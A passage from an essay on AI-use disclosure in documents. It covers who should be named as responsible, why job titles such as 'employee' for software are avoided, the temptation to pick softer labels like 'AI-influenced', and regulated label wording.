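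Naming someone can also be unfair. If the analyst's managers make her produce 30 memos a day, putting her name on each one would make her a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for errors she had little power to prevent. The person named should have had the time, information and authority to correct the work. If the organization set the conditions, the disclosure should name it too. A line such as "The parks department is responsible for this memo; contact the budget director with questions" would be fairer to her than making her sign.

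### Job titles and better-liked words

A rule against job titles for software has limited experimental support. Calling AI an "employee" reduced error detection only in a small subgroup of managers, and calling it a "teammate" did not increase overall acceptance among the students who read about it. The stronger reason for the rule, though an inference, is that an employee has duties and can lose her job, so a reader who takes the word seriously will think somebody else was responsible for the figures. Organizations lose almost nothing by avoiding such titles in disclosures, so weak evidence is enough to justify the rule.

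Banning every human-sounding word isn't enough. Nobody has shown that "assistant" makes people check less, and the kernel developers use it in the title of a document that makes clear who is responsible. "My AI assistant suggested three headings" is a good disclosure if that is what happened.

The last rule, not to choose a word because people like it better, rests on ethics alone. Experiments can only show that there is a temptation to break it. Readers of the fashion story believed it more when it was labeled "AI-influenced" than when it was labeled "AI-generated", so an organization might be tempted to call a memo "AI-influenced" when a model had drafted it, which would be deceptive.

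The rule is harder to apply when two phrases are equally accurate. A writer can honestly choose the one that sounds friendlier. A reasonable test is whether readers would feel misled by the phrase if they later learned exactly how the work was done. "Drafted with an AI tool" might pass this test for a memo whose author had checked every line, but fail it for the analyst's memo.

Lawmakers can remove the temptation by prescribing the wording, as China has done, but then her memo would carry the same label as one that an expert rewrote and verified. They could require a standard label followed by a sentence, in the writer's own words, about what the AI was used for and how its output was checked. The writer could still lie, but she would have to make a specific false claim.
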